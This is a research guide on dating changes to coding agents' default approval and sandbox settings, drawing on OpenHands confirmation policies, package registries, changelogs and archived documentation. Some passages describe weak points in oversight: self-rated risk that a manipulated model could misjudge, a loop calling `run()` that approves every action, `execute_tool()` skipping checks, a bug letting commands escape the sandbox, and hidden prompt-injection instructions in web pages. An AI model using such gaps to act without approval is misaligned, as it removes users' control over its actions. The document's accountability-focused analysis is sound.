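V0's network setting needs to be read as carefully as Gemini CLI's. `use_host_network` was false, which only stopped the container from sharing the computer's own network connection. This is not evidence that the agent was offline, because a Docker container normally reaches the internet through a virtual network instead.

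In the web interface, settings the user had saved there took precedence over the configuration file, so V0 has the same difficulty with existing users as Cline does.

### OpenHands V1 and its three confirmation policies

The rewrite changed the names and location of the settings. OpenHands V1 calls the environment a "sandbox" instead of a "runtime", and it replaces the on-off setting `confirmation_mode` with `confirmation_policy`, which has three possible values. The code for `confirmation_policy` is in a separate repository, `software-agent-sdk`, which contains the SDK, a toolkit that developers use to build their own agents.

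Searching the new repository for `confirmation_mode` is misleading because it still matches an SDK property, `is_confirmation_mode_active`, which only indicates whether confirmation is on. The default is defined elsewhere, under the new name.

The word "sandbox" can also mislead. V1 has a "process sandbox", which runs the agent as an ordinary program on the user's machine, and OpenHands warns that it offers "no sandbox isolation". OpenHands says Docker is still the default, but a user can select the process sandbox through the old `RUNTIME` variable. A history should record that choice as having no sandbox. Even with Docker, some ways of starting OpenHands make the current folder available inside the container, so the agent can work on the user's real files.

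Of the three confirmation policies, `AlwaysConfirm` requires approval for every action, `NeverConfirm` requires it for none, and only `ConfirmRisky` takes an action's risk rating into account. OpenHands' *Security* gives reading a file as an example of low risk, editing one as medium and deleting one as high. If an action has not been rated, its risk is unknown.

| Action | `NeverConfirm` | `ConfirmRisky` with its own defaults | `AlwaysConfirm` |
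| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read a file | No approval | No approval | Approval |
| Edit a file | No approval | No approval | Approval |
| Delete a file | No approval | Approval | Approval |
| Action with unknown risk | No approval | Approval | Approval |

OpenHands labels `ConfirmRisky` "Default Policy". If new conversations use that policy, V1's default is stricter than V0's, which required no approval. If they use `NeverConfirm`, the approval default has not changed.

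### Is `ConfirmRisky` really the default?

The evidence points against `ConfirmRisky` in the SDK and the command-line version, and leaves the web application open.

| Product surface | Documented or declared default | How firm is this? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SDK | `NeverConfirm` | Probable, from a schema that uses the SDK's classes |
| Command-line version | Always ask | Stated in the documentation, not checked in the code |
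| Web application | Unknown | The schema gives `NeverConfirm`, but the application may send another value |

The schema in OpenHands' *On Conversation Update* describes the record that OpenHands' servers exchange when a conversation starts, pauses or ends. The field `confirmation_policy` defaults to `NeverConfirm`, and the analyser is optional. The schema's names refer to classes in the SDK, so the default very likely comes from there. But a schema's default applies only when a program omits the field, and the web application could fill it in every time, from the user's settings or its own default.

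Two short tests would resolve most of this. In the SDK, a developer can create a conversation without choosing a policy and print the policy stored in its state. In the web application, a new user can start a conversation without changing any settings, and someone with server access can read the record sent at the start. The notes should include the version tested, because the result may have changed since the rewrite.

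If the SDK's default is `NeverConfirm`, it is looser in practice than V0's. V0 did not prompt for confirmation either, but it ran the agent in a container. An SDK conversation with a local workspace runs on the developer's machine, so by default there would be neither a prompt nor a container. OpenHands recommends `NeverConfirm` for fully autonomous agents and trusted environments.

"Default Policy" may mean the policy that OpenHands recommends. The documentation uses "default" in other senses too. OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation* calls `LLMSecurityAnalyzer` the "default implementation" of an analyser, but developers have to attach it to a conversation themselves. They also have to set a policy, because adding an analyser alone does not change when the agent asks for confirmation.

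The default analyser is a weak check on the model's actions. *Security* describes an architecture in which the model rates the risk of its own action as it proposes it, and the analyser passes that rating on. The guide to action confirmation instead describes a separate model that reviews each action, but OpenHands' code reference supports the first account. The difference matters because a model that has misjudged an action, or that someone has manipulated, may well misjudge the action's risk too. OpenHands acknowledges that manipulation is possible and offers alternative analysers that use fixed patterns.

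It is also unclear what happens when a developer selects `ConfirmRisky` but attaches no analyser. In the code reference, an action without a rating has unknown risk, and `ConfirmRisky` requires approval for unknown risk, so the agent should ask for approval of every action. But according to OpenHands, confirmation mode counts as active only when an analyser is attached, which might mean that the agent never asks. An official example supports the first reading, because it makes the analyser optional and still expects `AlwaysConfirm` to pause the agent. Because the two readings differ so much, a researcher should run the code to check.

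Even `AlwaysConfirm` does not guarantee that a person is involved. In the SDK, the agent pauses when it needs approval, and the developer's program has to prompt someone for it. If the program calls `run()` again without doing so, OpenHands treats the call as approval and carries out the pending actions, so a program that calls `run()` in a loop approves everything. Another function, `execute_tool()`, skips both the policy and the analyser. To establish the effective default of a product built on the SDK, a researcher also has to read that product's code.

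The limit on an agent's steps also became looser. V0 let an agent take up to 100 steps by default, and the V1 schema allows 500 in a single run. This limit falls outside the definition of a default permission and doesn't affect what the agent may do, but an unattended agent can now take many more steps before it has to stop.

### The OpenHands command line and its replacement

OpenHands' *Terminal (CLI)* describes the strictest of these defaults. A user who starts the program with no options has to confirm every action. `--llm-approve` uses a model-based analyser to decide when to ask, and `--always-approve` approves everything.

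The names are easy to mix up. `--always-approve` lets the program act without the user's confirmation, so it corresponds to the policy `NeverConfirm`, while `AlwaysConfirm` requires confirmation every time. A search for "always" across the repositories will return both `--always-approve` and `AlwaysConfirm`, and a careless reader could record the loosest option as the strictest.

The documented default may also be newer than these options. Their names would have stayed the same even if the default had changed from never asking to always asking. A researcher should therefore find the commit that added the options, check what the program did when none was set, and look for later changes to that behavior.

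This default now matters less for new users because, according to OpenHands' *Command Reference*, the developers no longer actively maintain the command-line version and recommend Agent Canvas for local installations. As with Codex's move from TypeScript to Rust, there may be no commit connecting the old default to the new one, so the history should include a separate starting entry for Agent Canvas.

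Agent Canvas can run agents from other vendors. *@openhands/agent-canvas*, a page by the software-package analysis company Socket, lists Claude Code, Codex and Gemini among them. When someone starts Codex through Agent Canvas, the permissions could come from Codex's defaults, the user's saved Codex settings or Agent Canvas. An incident report that names only "Codex" would leave out the program that may have set the permissions.

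### Where each default sits

| Agent | Where the default sits | A search that would miss a change | A better check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini CLI | The value `default`, and the rules for each tool | `defaultApprovalMode`, when a tool moves from "ask" to "allow" | Compare the rules and run the same actions in both versions |
| Cline | The starting settings, the copy saved on each machine, and the instructions for `requires_approval` | The starting value of a setting, when a migration changes existing users' permissions | Update an old installation that has saved settings |
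| OpenHands | A V0 class, the SDK's policy, and the code of each product that uses the SDK | `confirmation_mode`, when the default is in `confirmation_policy` in another repository | Start a new conversation on each surface and read its policy |

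## Which release carried a change to users?

A new default in the main branch affects only people who build the agent from source. Everyone else gets it when they install a published version that contains it. `git tag --contains` lists the candidate versions, but a researcher has to check the place users download the agent from to learn when they could first install one.

Users usually install command-line agents from a package registry, a public server where installers fetch programs by name and version. Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Claude Code are on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and the OpenHands SDK is on PyPI, the main one for Python. Cline is on VS Code's extension marketplace. Many projects also create a GitHub release page for each tag, with notes and files to download.

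### Publication dates and later alterations

GitHub stores two dates for every release. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for releases*, `created_at`, despite its name, is the date of the commit behind the release, while `published_at` is the publication date. If a vendor publishes a version two weeks after its last commit, someone who copies `created_at` will record a release date two weeks too early.

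Developers can normally edit a release's notes, replace its files or delete it. Since October 2025, they have also been able to make new releases immutable, which locks the tag and the attached files, according to GitHub's *Immutable releases are now generally available* (2025). Older releases are not covered unless the developers republish them, so Codex 0.15.0, from August 2025, did not have this protection when it came out. GitHub's *Immutable releases* adds that developers can still delete an immutable release and then its tag, but cannot reuse the tag's name. The listed protections do not include the wording of the notes.

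npm records a publication time for each version, which the command `npm view @google/gemini-cli time` prints. The same record has a `modified` time, but a comment in the code of Tangled's *a fast, modern browser for the npm registry* warns that this can change when a maintainer joins or leaves. The `created` time can mislead too. In npm's record for a small test package, it is more than five hours later than the publication of version 1.0.0. The time next to the version number is the one to use. It is in UTC, so a version that came out on a Monday evening in California has Tuesday's date.

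A vendor can do little to alter this record. Under npm's policy, nobody can change the contents of a published version or reuse its number, even if the vendor withdraws it. Once 72 hours have passed since publication, a vendor can withdraw a package only if no other public package depends on it, it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and it has a single owner. Any popular agent exceeds the download limit. The vendor can still mark a version as deprecated, which adds a warning but leaves the files available. Copies also survive on mirrors of the registry. *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!*, an older npm post, mentions several thousand of them.

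PyPI offers weaker protection, because a project's owners can delete their files at any time. Woodruff and Challande (2024) proposed a 72-hour limit in *PEP 763*, but withdrew it in September 2025 after a discussion about whether it was the right way to change PyPI's policy. One of their cases shows that the registry and the repository are not always independent. In June 2023, the maintainer of python-sonarqube-api deleted every release before 2.0.2 and then force-pushed over the repository's tags, so users could no longer easily compare the old versions.

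Owners cannot replace a file with a different one of the same name, though. Stufft (2015), in *Closing the Delete File + Re-upload File Loophole*, announced that PyPI would refuse any filename it had already seen. Until July 2026, owners could still add files to an old version, for example to support another operating system. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) describes the limit that now applies. In the discussion *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, a database query found 1,295 projects that, over roughly a year, had added files to a release at least 14 days old. PyPI gives an upload time for each file. For an older version of the OpenHands SDK, the earliest upload time is the best release date, but an incident investigator needs the upload time of the file that the affected user installed.

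VS Code's marketplace lists an extension's recent versions with dates. Some editors based on VS Code use another marketplace, Open VSX, so one version of Cline can have two release dates. A publisher can take an extension down, so it is worth saving the extension file, which is an ordinary ZIP archive.

| Record | Date to use | What the vendor can do later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Git tag | None, since a tag doesn't prove publication | Move or delete it, unless an immutable release locks it |
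| GitHub release | `published_at` | Edit the notes, replace the files or delete the release; immutability locks the files |
| npm version | The time listed for that version | Add a warning, or withdraw it under strict conditions |
| PyPI file | Its upload time | Delete it, but not replace it under the same name |
| Marketplace version | The date in the version history | Take the extension down |

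For agents on npm, the registry's entry for a version is the hardest of these records to alter, and the text of a GitHub release note is among the easiest.

### Nightly, preview and stable versions

The first tag that contains a commit may belong to a build that few people ran. Google's *Gemini CLI releases* describes three release channels. A nightly version comes out at midnight UTC with everything on the main branch. Each Tuesday at about 20:00 UTC, the latest nightly becomes the preview, and the previous preview becomes the stable version.

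If a developer merges a new default on a Wednesday morning, it appears in that night's nightly, the following Tuesday's preview, and the stable version a week later, 13 days after the merge. The schedule implies a delay of about 8 to 15 days between merge and stable release, depending on the day and hour of the merge. Google's *Gemini CLI installation, execution, and releases* gives stable as the default installation, so for most users the relevant date is the release of the first stable version containing the change. Preview versions also have some regular users, because Google's *Release confidence strategy* requires maintainers to use each one for at least a week.

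The name of a nightly build can suggest the wrong stable release. Google's changelog for stable version 0.23.0 includes version-number updates for builds named `0.21.0-nightly`, dated 16 to 20 December 2025. Those builds contained changes that stable users first got in 0.23.0, so a researcher who relied on the `0.21.0` in the name would place the changes two versions too early.

Release dates inferred from a published schedule can also be wrong. Google's *Gemini CLI release notes* date version 0.54.0 to Thursday, 6 August 2026. Releasebot's *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes*, an automated digest, dates version 0.64.0 to Wednesday, 14 October. Ten versions in 69 days is almost exactly the scheduled rate of one a week, but neither date falls on a Tuesday, the scheduled release day.

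Each channel is an npm label, called a dist-tag, that points to one version. Someone who installs Gemini CLI without naming a channel gets the version labelled `latest`. If a release turns out to be bad, Google prefers to point the label back at an older version. New users then get the older default again, without a new version or commit. npm's publication times do not show that the label moved, so a researcher would need an old copy of the registry record or evidence from users' machines.

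Google's release process starts by reading the current version of each channel from the npm registry, then checks that a git tag and a GitHub release exist for it. But a developer who releases a version by hand can skip the GitHub release, so a search limited to GitHub's release pages could miss that version.

### Backports

A backport is a copy of a change that developers apply to an older line of releases. In Gemini CLI, a maintainer can request one with a comment on the original pull request. An automated process then copies the commit to a release branch, where the copy gets a new identifier.

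Pull request #15601, which changed how the policy engine handles lists of allowed shell commands, shows how `git tag --contains` can date a change too late. The pull request entered the main branch as commit `37be162`. Google's changelog lists it among the changes in 0.24.0-preview, and the name of one nightly version, `0.24.0-nightly.20251227.37be16243`, includes the commit's identifier. But Google also copied the commit into 0.23.0-preview.3, and the notes for the stable version 0.23.0 list that copy. Because `git tag --contains 37be162` doesn't find copies, it omits 0.23.0 and dates the change one stable version late.

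To find backports, a researcher can search the release notes and the commit messages on all branches for the original identifier or the pull request number. The researcher also needs to read the backported code. In the notes for 0.23.0, Google marked two of the six backports "[CONFLICTS]", which means the older code differed too much for an automatic copy. Someone had to adapt those two changes, so they may not behave like the originals.

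### Automatic updates and pinned versions

How soon a user gets the new default after a release depends on how their copy updates. If automatic updates are on, the agent can start behaving differently without the user doing anything.

Automatic updates can also move people between channels. changelogs-info's *Gemini CLI*, a third-party collection of release notes, lists a fix (#26132) next to a nightly build from 28 April 2026. The fix was meant to "prevent automatic updates from switching to less stable channels". Before it, automatic updates probably moved some people from the stable version to a preview or nightly one, so they got new defaults early.

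Other users pin a version, which tells the installer to keep it. The maintainers of Nixpkgs, a software collection, pin Claude Code. In one update, recorded in a copy hosted by the US national laboratory ORNL, they moved directly from 1.0.109 to 1.0.113. Anyone who installed the program from that collection skipped the three version numbers in between. If Anthropic had loosened a default in 1.0.110 and reversed it in 1.0.112, those users would never have had the looser default.

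The file that records this pin has two kinds of entry. One is a range, `^1.0.113`, which permits that version or any later one below 2.0. The other gives the exact version, the download address and a hash (a fingerprint computed from the package's contents). Only the exact entry is good evidence of what a machine ran. A researcher can also use the hash to check that a package downloaded today is the same file.

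Pinning an agent's version does not necessarily fix the versions of the other packages it needs. For products built on the OpenHands SDK, the default confirmation policy is probably in the SDK, so reinstalling an old version of such a product today could bring in a newer SDK with a different default. *What's new in pip 26.0* (ichard26, 2026) describes an option that can prevent this, `--uploaded-prior-to`, which makes the Python installer pip ignore every package uploaded after a given time.

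### Reading a published package

When the source is closed, the published package may be the only code that outsiders can examine. These steps work for an agent on npm:

1. Download the exact version with `npm pack`, which saves the package without installing it.
2. Unpack it, and check `package.json` for other packages that contain part of the program.
3. Search the code for text that the packaging process has to keep, such as the names of settings and the wording of prompts.
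4. Do the same with the version before, and compare the code around each match.

Vendors often shorten variable names before publishing, and the short names can differ between builds, so comparing whole files produces thousands of meaningless differences. But setting names stay the same because users have to type them. The licence may restrict this kind of analysis, so it is worth reading first.

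The second step matters even for open agents. Google publishes Gemini CLI on npm as readable JavaScript, but splits it between `@google/gemini-cli` and `@google/gemini-cli-core`. The policy engine appears, from pull request titles, to be in the core package, so searching only the first package would miss it. The version on GitHub's release page combines everything in one file.

Such searches became harder for Claude Code on 17 April 2026. Anthropic's *Changelog* records that version 2.1.113 replaced the bundled JavaScript with a native binary, a file of machine code for one type of computer. Anthropic (2026) explained in a summary of that week's releases that the npm package now fetches a separate package for each platform, such as `@anthropic-ai/claude-code-darwin-arm64` for recent Macs. People who used Anthropic's standalone installer already had the binary.

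Up to version 2.1.112, someone could download Claude Code from npm and read the code that controlled when it asked for approval, though with shortened names. In later versions, the main package contains little of the program. For version 2.1.198, Tech Dev Notes' *install.cjs* lists files including a licence, a README, type definitions and a script that puts the right binary in place.

The binary may still be partly readable. According to a post on DEV Community, Anthropic still writes Claude Code in TypeScript and uses Bun to turn it into an executable. Bun first combines the program into a single JavaScript file. If the executable contains that file as text, `strings`, which prints the readable text in a binary, may recover setting names and whole functions. If Anthropic compiles the code further, only fragments will be readable. Researchers also have to examine each platform's binary, because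 defaults can differ between operating systems.

Old packages keep their contents, so the change does not affect research into earlier versions. A researcher could still use the npm package from March 2026 to determine whether Claude Code asked for approval before every shell command that month, as Anthropic claimed. The move to auto mode by default is harder to check this way because it began with version 2.1.228.

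### Changelogs as evidence

Most changes to software never appear in its release notes. *An Empirical Study of Software Release Notes* (Abebe, Ali and Hassan, 2016) examined 85 release notes from 15 software systems and found that most listed only 6% to 26% of the issues the developers had addressed. Many of the omitted issues may have been too small to interest users, but developers also leave out important changes. *Demystifying Software Release Note Issues on GitHub* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2022) analysed 1,731 reports of problems with release notes and found that developers were more likely to leave information out than to get it wrong, especially when a change could break users' existing setups. Neither study covers coding agents, whose release notes may omit more or fewer changes.

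The release notes for Gemini CLI are unusually full because Google lists the title of almost every pull request, so a relevant line is easy to miss. One of about 100 entries in 0.24.0-preview is "default folder trust to untrusted for enhanced security" (#15943), but the highlights at the top mention only a new feature called Agent Skills. In 0.23.0, Google put the option to allow a tool in all future sessions behind a setting that is off by default (#15322), and the highlights omit that too. Both changes sound stricter, but a title is not enough to classify them. Another entry in 0.24.0-preview, "Make default settings apply" (#15354), suggests that some declared defaults had not been taking effect, but it doesn't list them.

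Summaries leave out even more. Releasebot describes Gemini CLI 0.64.0 as an update focused on reliability and omits a fix to how folder trust works in headless runs, which appears in the list below the summary. Anthropic's summary for the week of 17 April says that some of Claude Code's rules for shell commands had become stricter, but omits two changes in the full changelog that loosened other rules. Version 2.1.111 stopped asking about read-only commands with wildcards, such as `ls *.ts`, and version 2.1.113 stopped asking about some commands that begin by changing to the current folder.

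Bug fixes deserve as much attention as announced changes. The 38 entries for 2.1.113 include a fix for commands that ran outside the sandbox without a permission prompt when a particular option was on. Some earlier versions therefore gave the agent more freedom than Anthropic intended, but the entry doesn't list them. Only tests or the old packages can show when the fault began.

Claude Code is closed source, but Anthropic generates its changelog page from `CHANGELOG.md`, a file in a public GitHub repository. The file's git history shows when Anthropic added or reworded an entry, a record that most web documentation lacks. The changelog has no entries for versions 2.1.102 to 2.1.104 or for 2.1.106. npm's list of publication times would show whether Anthropic skipped those numbers or published the versions without notes.

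A changelog entry is good evidence that the vendor meant a version to contain a change, but a missing entry is only weak evidence that nothing changed.

### Defaults switched from a server

None of these records can date a default that the vendor switches from a server, because the change comes without a new version. Anthropic noted in the changelog for 2.1.111 that a tool for running PowerShell commands was "progressively rolling out" on Windows, so two people with the same version could have different tools. In Gemini CLI, #15214 lets a remote flag turn preview features on or off when the user has not chosen, and #15935 introduced settings that administrators control remotely. A researcher can find such a switch in the package, and perhaps the value the program uses when it cannot reach the server, but not what the server sent to a given user on a given day. The rollout date therefore has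 to come from the vendor's announcements, its documentation or logs from users' machines.

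## What can archived documentation establish?

When a vendor changes a default from its own servers, the best public evidence is often a web page. Vendors overwrite these pages and rarely publish a history of the edits, so researchers depend on whatever copies web archives saved. Comparing those copies can show when the documentation changed, but not when the vendor rolled out the new default.

### Querying the index

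The Wayback Machine's calendar is fine for opening a single capture, but to date a change it is better to query the index behind it. The index is a table in a format called CDX, with one line per capture. Archive-It, the Internet Archive's service for institutions that build their own collections, explains the queries in a guide to its own index, whose software derives from the Wayback Machine's. Only the page's address is compulsory. Adding `from=20260201` and `to=20260331` limits the results to February and March 2026, and `fl=timestamp,statuscode,digest` selects three columns. For a hypothetical page about an agent's permissions, the result might look like this, with the digests shortened:

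| Timestamp | Status code | Digest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20260202081500 | 200 | L5DW |
| 20260303141000 | 200 | L5DW |
| 20260311020000 | 301 | 3I42 |
| 20260329193000 | 200 | Q7KM |

The Library of Congress' *CDX Internet Archive Index File* defines the fields. The timestamp is the time of the capture in GMT, so, like npm's publication times, it can be a day later than the date in California. The status code is the web server's response, where 200 means it delivered a page, 301 means the page has moved, and 404 means it found no page. The digest is a hash of the content, so two captures with the same digest contain the same file.

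The option `collapse=digest` removes a line if its digest matches that of the line before. This quickly shows roughly how many versions the archive holds, but it keeps only the first capture of each run. In the example, it would remove the capture of 3 March, so the old text would appear to have been last captured on 2 February, and the gap before the new text would look like 55 days instead of 26. The final search for the boundary should therefore omit this option.

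If there are hundreds of captures, the researcher can open one in the middle, check whether it has the old or the new text, and keep halving the range. As with `git bisect`, this finds only one change if there were several. Adding `id_` after the timestamp in a capture's address returns the stored file without the archive's toolbar. The Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine APIs* (2013) describes a simpler lookup, but it returns only the capture closest to a requested time, and one capture can't show when the text changed.

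### From two captures to a date

Suppose the capture of 3 March has the old text and the capture of 29 March has the new text. The vendor edited the page at some point in those 26 days. The midpoint, 16 March, is at most 13 days from the date of the edit, and 6.5 days from it on average if the edit was equally likely at every moment.

Some dates in the interval are probably more likely than others, because vendors often edit documentation around a release. If a new version came out on 24 March, that may be a better guess than 16 March. But it is still a guess, so a history should give the whole interval, because "16 March" alone looks as precise as a date from a commit.

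The redirect of 11 March shows that the page moved, and the new address has its own captures. If one of them dates from 11 March and already has the new text, the interval shrinks to eight days.

How long a default lasted is less certain than when it began or ended, because the uncertainties in both dates add up. Suppose the vendor restored the old text between captures of 5 and 25 May. The new text was then online for at least 37 days (29 March to 5 May) and at most 83 (3 March to 25 May). The captures also can't establish which vendor changed first if another made the same change between 20 March and 2 April, because the two date ranges overlap.

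### How much did the archives save?

In *How Much of the Web Is Archived?*, Ainsworth, AlSum and colleagues (2012) looked for archived copies of web addresses from four kinds of source, including search engines and link-sharing sites. Depending on the source, between 35% and 90% of the addresses had at least one copy, but no more than 31.3% were copied more than once a month. Archives have grown since then, but a change to a page captured once a month can still be dated only to within about a month, and Google's schedule for Gemini CLI allows about four stable releases in that time.

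*Archiving Software Surrogates on the Web for Future Reference* (2017) examined software cited in scientific publications and found that web archive coverage of the software's pages was poor. Only around 20% of the pages had a capture from the year of the most-cited publication that mentioned the software.

A more recent test suggests that even an existing capture can lack what a researcher needs. *PixelConfig* (2026), a study of Meta Pixel, tracking code that website owners install, compared live websites with their latest captures. It found the code on 101 of 1,000 popular sites and 72 of 1,000 health sites, but the code was missing from the captures of 51 of those popular sites and 29 of those health sites. A few of the captures contained an error message, and four contained only the archive's own toolbar.

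On another measure in that study, the Wayback Machine had a capture from within a year for 68.3% of the configuration files on popular sites and 18.1% of those on health sites. The documentation of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic probably has better coverage than an average website, but this may not be true of every subpage. A page about sandbox settings is much less prominent than a home page.

Other archives are worth checking for extra dates, even though the Internet Archive had nearly everything that the others held in the samples of *Profiling Web Archive Coverage for Top-Level Domain and Content Language* (2013). Another archive may have captured the same page on a different day, and a capture midway through an interval can halve it. Portugal's web archive accepts the same kind of query, as described in Arquivo.pt's *URL search*.

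Archived captures can also change or disappear. In *Where Did the Web Archive Go?*, Aturban, Nelson and Weigle (2021) followed 16,627 captures in 17 archives for 14 months. Four archives moved to new addresses in that time, which affected 537 of their 1,981 captures in the sample. The researchers found 517 of these again, but with a different capture time, status code or original address, and could not find the other 20. Anyone who relies on a capture should save the file and note its address, timestamp and digest.

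### Captures that mislead

A changed digest is weak evidence of a changed default, because even a new copyright year in the footer or a corrected typo produces a new digest. In the study of software pages, the digest had changed for almost all pages with earlier captures. An unchanged digest is more informative because it rules out any edit to the stored file.

That reasoning fails if the stored file doesn't contain the text. Many sites send the browser an almost empty page and a script that fetches the text separately. The page's digest can then stay the same even if the documentation changes completely. The archive may also combine a page with text from another date, a fault that *Right HTML, Wrong JSON* (2023) describes. (JSON is a common format for the data such scripts fetch.) The researcher should look up the capture time of the file that contains the words, which may differ from the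 time shown at the top of the screen.

Even an ordinary web page consists of many files, which a crawler collects one at a time. *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (2014) reports many archived pages whose parts were captured more than a year apart. Such a gap may be harmless, since an image captured a year later may not have changed. But even files captured within seconds can fail to match if someone updated the site between requests. For documentation, a mismatched image rarely matters unless it is a screenshot of the permission settings.

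The web addresses of documents also change. When Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected old privacy policies for *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, they found that OpenAI had moved its policy to a different folder on its website. They located the earlier address through the Wayback Machine's site map, which lists the pages archived under a domain. Without the earlier address, the policy's history would have appeared to begin on the day of the move.

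Large websites also keep several copies of each page, which may not all update at once. A crawler that reaches an outdated copy stores old text under a new timestamp. *Archiving the Relaxed Consistency Web* (2013) describes this problem and notes that archives capture pages too rarely to reveal it. Even a large site's home page had only 512 captures in March 2013, about 16 a day.

### Two OpenAI pages out of order

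Two copies of OpenAI's page about the Codex sandbox, stored ten days apart in 2026, show why captures need a check for revision order.

| Subject | Copy of 26 May | Copy of 5 June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `--full-auto` | Absent, with the separate flags written out | Recommended as the lower-risk preset for automation |
| Who reviews requests | The user by default, or a reviewer agent | Not mentioned |
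| A security restriction on Ubuntu | Instructions for two versions of Ubuntu | One command |
| Reusable permission profiles | Not mentioned | One paragraph |

The copy of 5 June appears to contain older text than the copy of 26 May. Otherwise, OpenAI would have removed `--full-auto` from the page by 26 May and restored it by 5 June. That is unlikely, because Vaughan dates the flag's deprecation to version 0.128.0, which was out by May, and OpenAI had also introduced auto-review by then. The June copy also has shorter Ubuntu instructions, and the May version reads like an expansion of them.

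The paragraph about permission profiles is evidence against that order, because it appears only in OpenAI's June copy. However, OpenAI may have moved it to another page before writing the May text. The May copy is a Markdown file (plain text with simple formatting marks), while the June copy is the page as a browser displays it, so OpenAI may have updated them at different times.

The index could show whether the June capture is a stale copy. A researcher would list the captures of both addresses from March to July and look for the June copy's digest. If the digest already appears in April, the June capture is stale. If it doesn't, the text of the April captures may still match the June copy. Either way, the default permissions were the same, because both copies describe `workspace-write` as the default mode for local work.

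Another pair of copies could lead someone to record a change that never happened. OpenAI's *Codex*, a plain-text export of the documentation stored on 11 March 2026, describes web search as on by default, with results from a stored index. A copy of OpenAI's *Configuring Codex* stored on 27 March describes web search as off by default. Someone who sorted the copies by date would conclude that OpenAI had changed the default that month.

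The 27 March text is almost certainly older than the 11 March export. It lists `on-failure` as an ordinary approval policy, although OpenAI had deprecated it in February, and describes the Windows sandbox as an experimental feature that users have to turn on. The 11 March export already describes this sandbox as standard and links to newer pages about configuration. OpenAI probably replaced *Configuring Codex* with those pages but left the old page online, where crawlers could still find it.

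OpenAI had therefore made the opposite change by 11 March 2026, turning web search on. Web search brings outside text to the model, though it does not give the agent's commands access to the network. OpenAI warns users to treat even stored results as untrusted, because a web page can contain hidden instructions for the agent.

### Plain-text files and Common Crawl

Exports like the one from 11 March avoid several of these problems. OpenAI publishes the whole Codex documentation as a single Markdown file, alongside an index called `llms.txt`. The text loads without a script, and the file has no footer that could change the digest. One capture also stores every page at the same moment, so if two pages in it contradict each other, both were online together in the export.

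When documentation is archived as a single file, a researcher can easily search it for defaults in parts of the product they might not think to check. Searching the March export for `approval_policy` leads to a passage about automations, which are scheduled tasks in the Codex desktop app. These run with the policy `never` unless an organisation forbids it, a default that the page about approvals does not mention.

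When documentation is exported as a single file, an edit to any page changes the digest of the whole file, so the digest doesn't show which page changed. The easiest way to find relevant edits is to save each capture as a commit in a new git repository and search the diffs for words such as "default" and "approval". The export may also lag behind the website.

Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that researchers can search by address, is another source of dates. It has its own crawler, so it may have visited a page in a month when the Wayback Machine didn't. It publishes its crawls separately, and each can be large. *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2020) reports that the creators of the PrivaSeer dataset extracted over a million English privacy policies from the May 2019 crawl alone. But a single crawl covers only one month, so dating a change requires several.

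### Sites that block archives

Since 2025, many publishers have stopped the Internet Archive from copying their pages because they fear AI companies will take articles from the archive. Reddit announced a block in 2025, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. Late that year, the *New York Times* imposed what the Wayback Machine's director called a "hard block", according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*.

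The available counts measure different things, so they don't show how fast blocking is growing. Techdirt cites Nieman Lab, a journalism research site, which counted 241 news sites with restrictions. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reports that 23 major news sites block a specific crawler. By June 2026, *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* had put the number of local outlets blocking the Archive at 340.

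None of these figures covers software documentation. AI vendors probably have less reason to block archives from their manuals, which they want both people and AI systems to read. In the Meta Pixel study, none of the sites in the validation sample had disallowed the Wayback Machine's usual crawlers, so the missing code had other causes.

The restrictions still affect research into defaults because news reports can show what a vendor's page said on a given day, and some of those reports may no longer reach the archive. The *Guardian* allows the crawler but has its articles excluded from the Wayback Machine's interface and from its API, which programs use to query the archive, so an empty result doesn't prove that nobody made a copy. The Internet Archive also limits how fast programs can send requests, so a large search needs pauses between queries.

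### When did auto mode become Claude Code's default?

Anthropic's announcement of auto mode shows that a single web page can leave it unclear when a default changed. The post is dated 7 August 2026, and its headline says auto mode "is now the default" for Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. The line below says the change will happen "soon", and the text gives 14 August as the date for three of those plans. Anthropic later added a note at the same address, dated 22 October, about its other apps.

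Each group of users needs its own date.

| Users | What the post states | Planned rollout date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pro, Max and Team, with no default set | New Claude Code sessions start in auto mode from 14 August | 14 August 2026 |
| Ultra, with no default set | The headline and instructions include them, but the sentence about 14 August does not | Unclear, perhaps also 14 August |
| People on these plans who had set another default | They may see a single prompt that offers the switch | None, since it depends on their answer |
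| Teams whose administrator had set a default | Nothing changes | None |
| Enterprise, the Claude API and four cloud platforms | Auto mode stays optional, and becomes the default "in the coming month" | By about 7 September |
| Pro, Max and Team users of most Claude apps | Auto mode becomes the default the week after 22 October | Week of 26 October |

The post describes plans and doesn't confirm that Anthropic kept to them. Version 2.1.283 may help date the actual change for Enterprise users, because from that version the default no longer depended on the subscription plan. But the October note says Enterprise administrators will get an email before auto mode becomes the default for their organisations. It is unclear whether this applies to Claude Code or only to the other apps.

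Relative dates are especially easy to misread on an edited page. A copy stored on 28 November contains both "in the coming month", which counts from 7 August, and "next week", which counts from 22 October. Someone who counted from the date of the copy would place the Enterprise change in December.

Anthropic marked the October note as an update but may have made other edits without marking them. Three passages are worth checking in archived captures from before 22 October.

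The headline may not have included Ultra at first. *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* (Mboizi, 2026), a news report from 10 August, lists only Pro, Max and Team. But Mboizi may have relied on the sentence about 14 August, which also omits Ultra. A capture from that weekend would show which plans were in the headline.

In an undated paragraph directly below the October note, Anthropic says it used its tests of Claude Code to strengthen auto mode "across all our products". The paragraph reads like part of the note, because the original announcement was only about Claude Code. If it was already there in August, Anthropic was describing a wider use of auto mode two months before the note.

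Mboizi also quotes a developer at the software company Gusto, who said that auto mode gave his team "a safer balance between speed and control". The 28 November copy has a passage about Gusto but doesn't include this quotation. Anthropic may have removed it, or Mboizi may have found it on another page.

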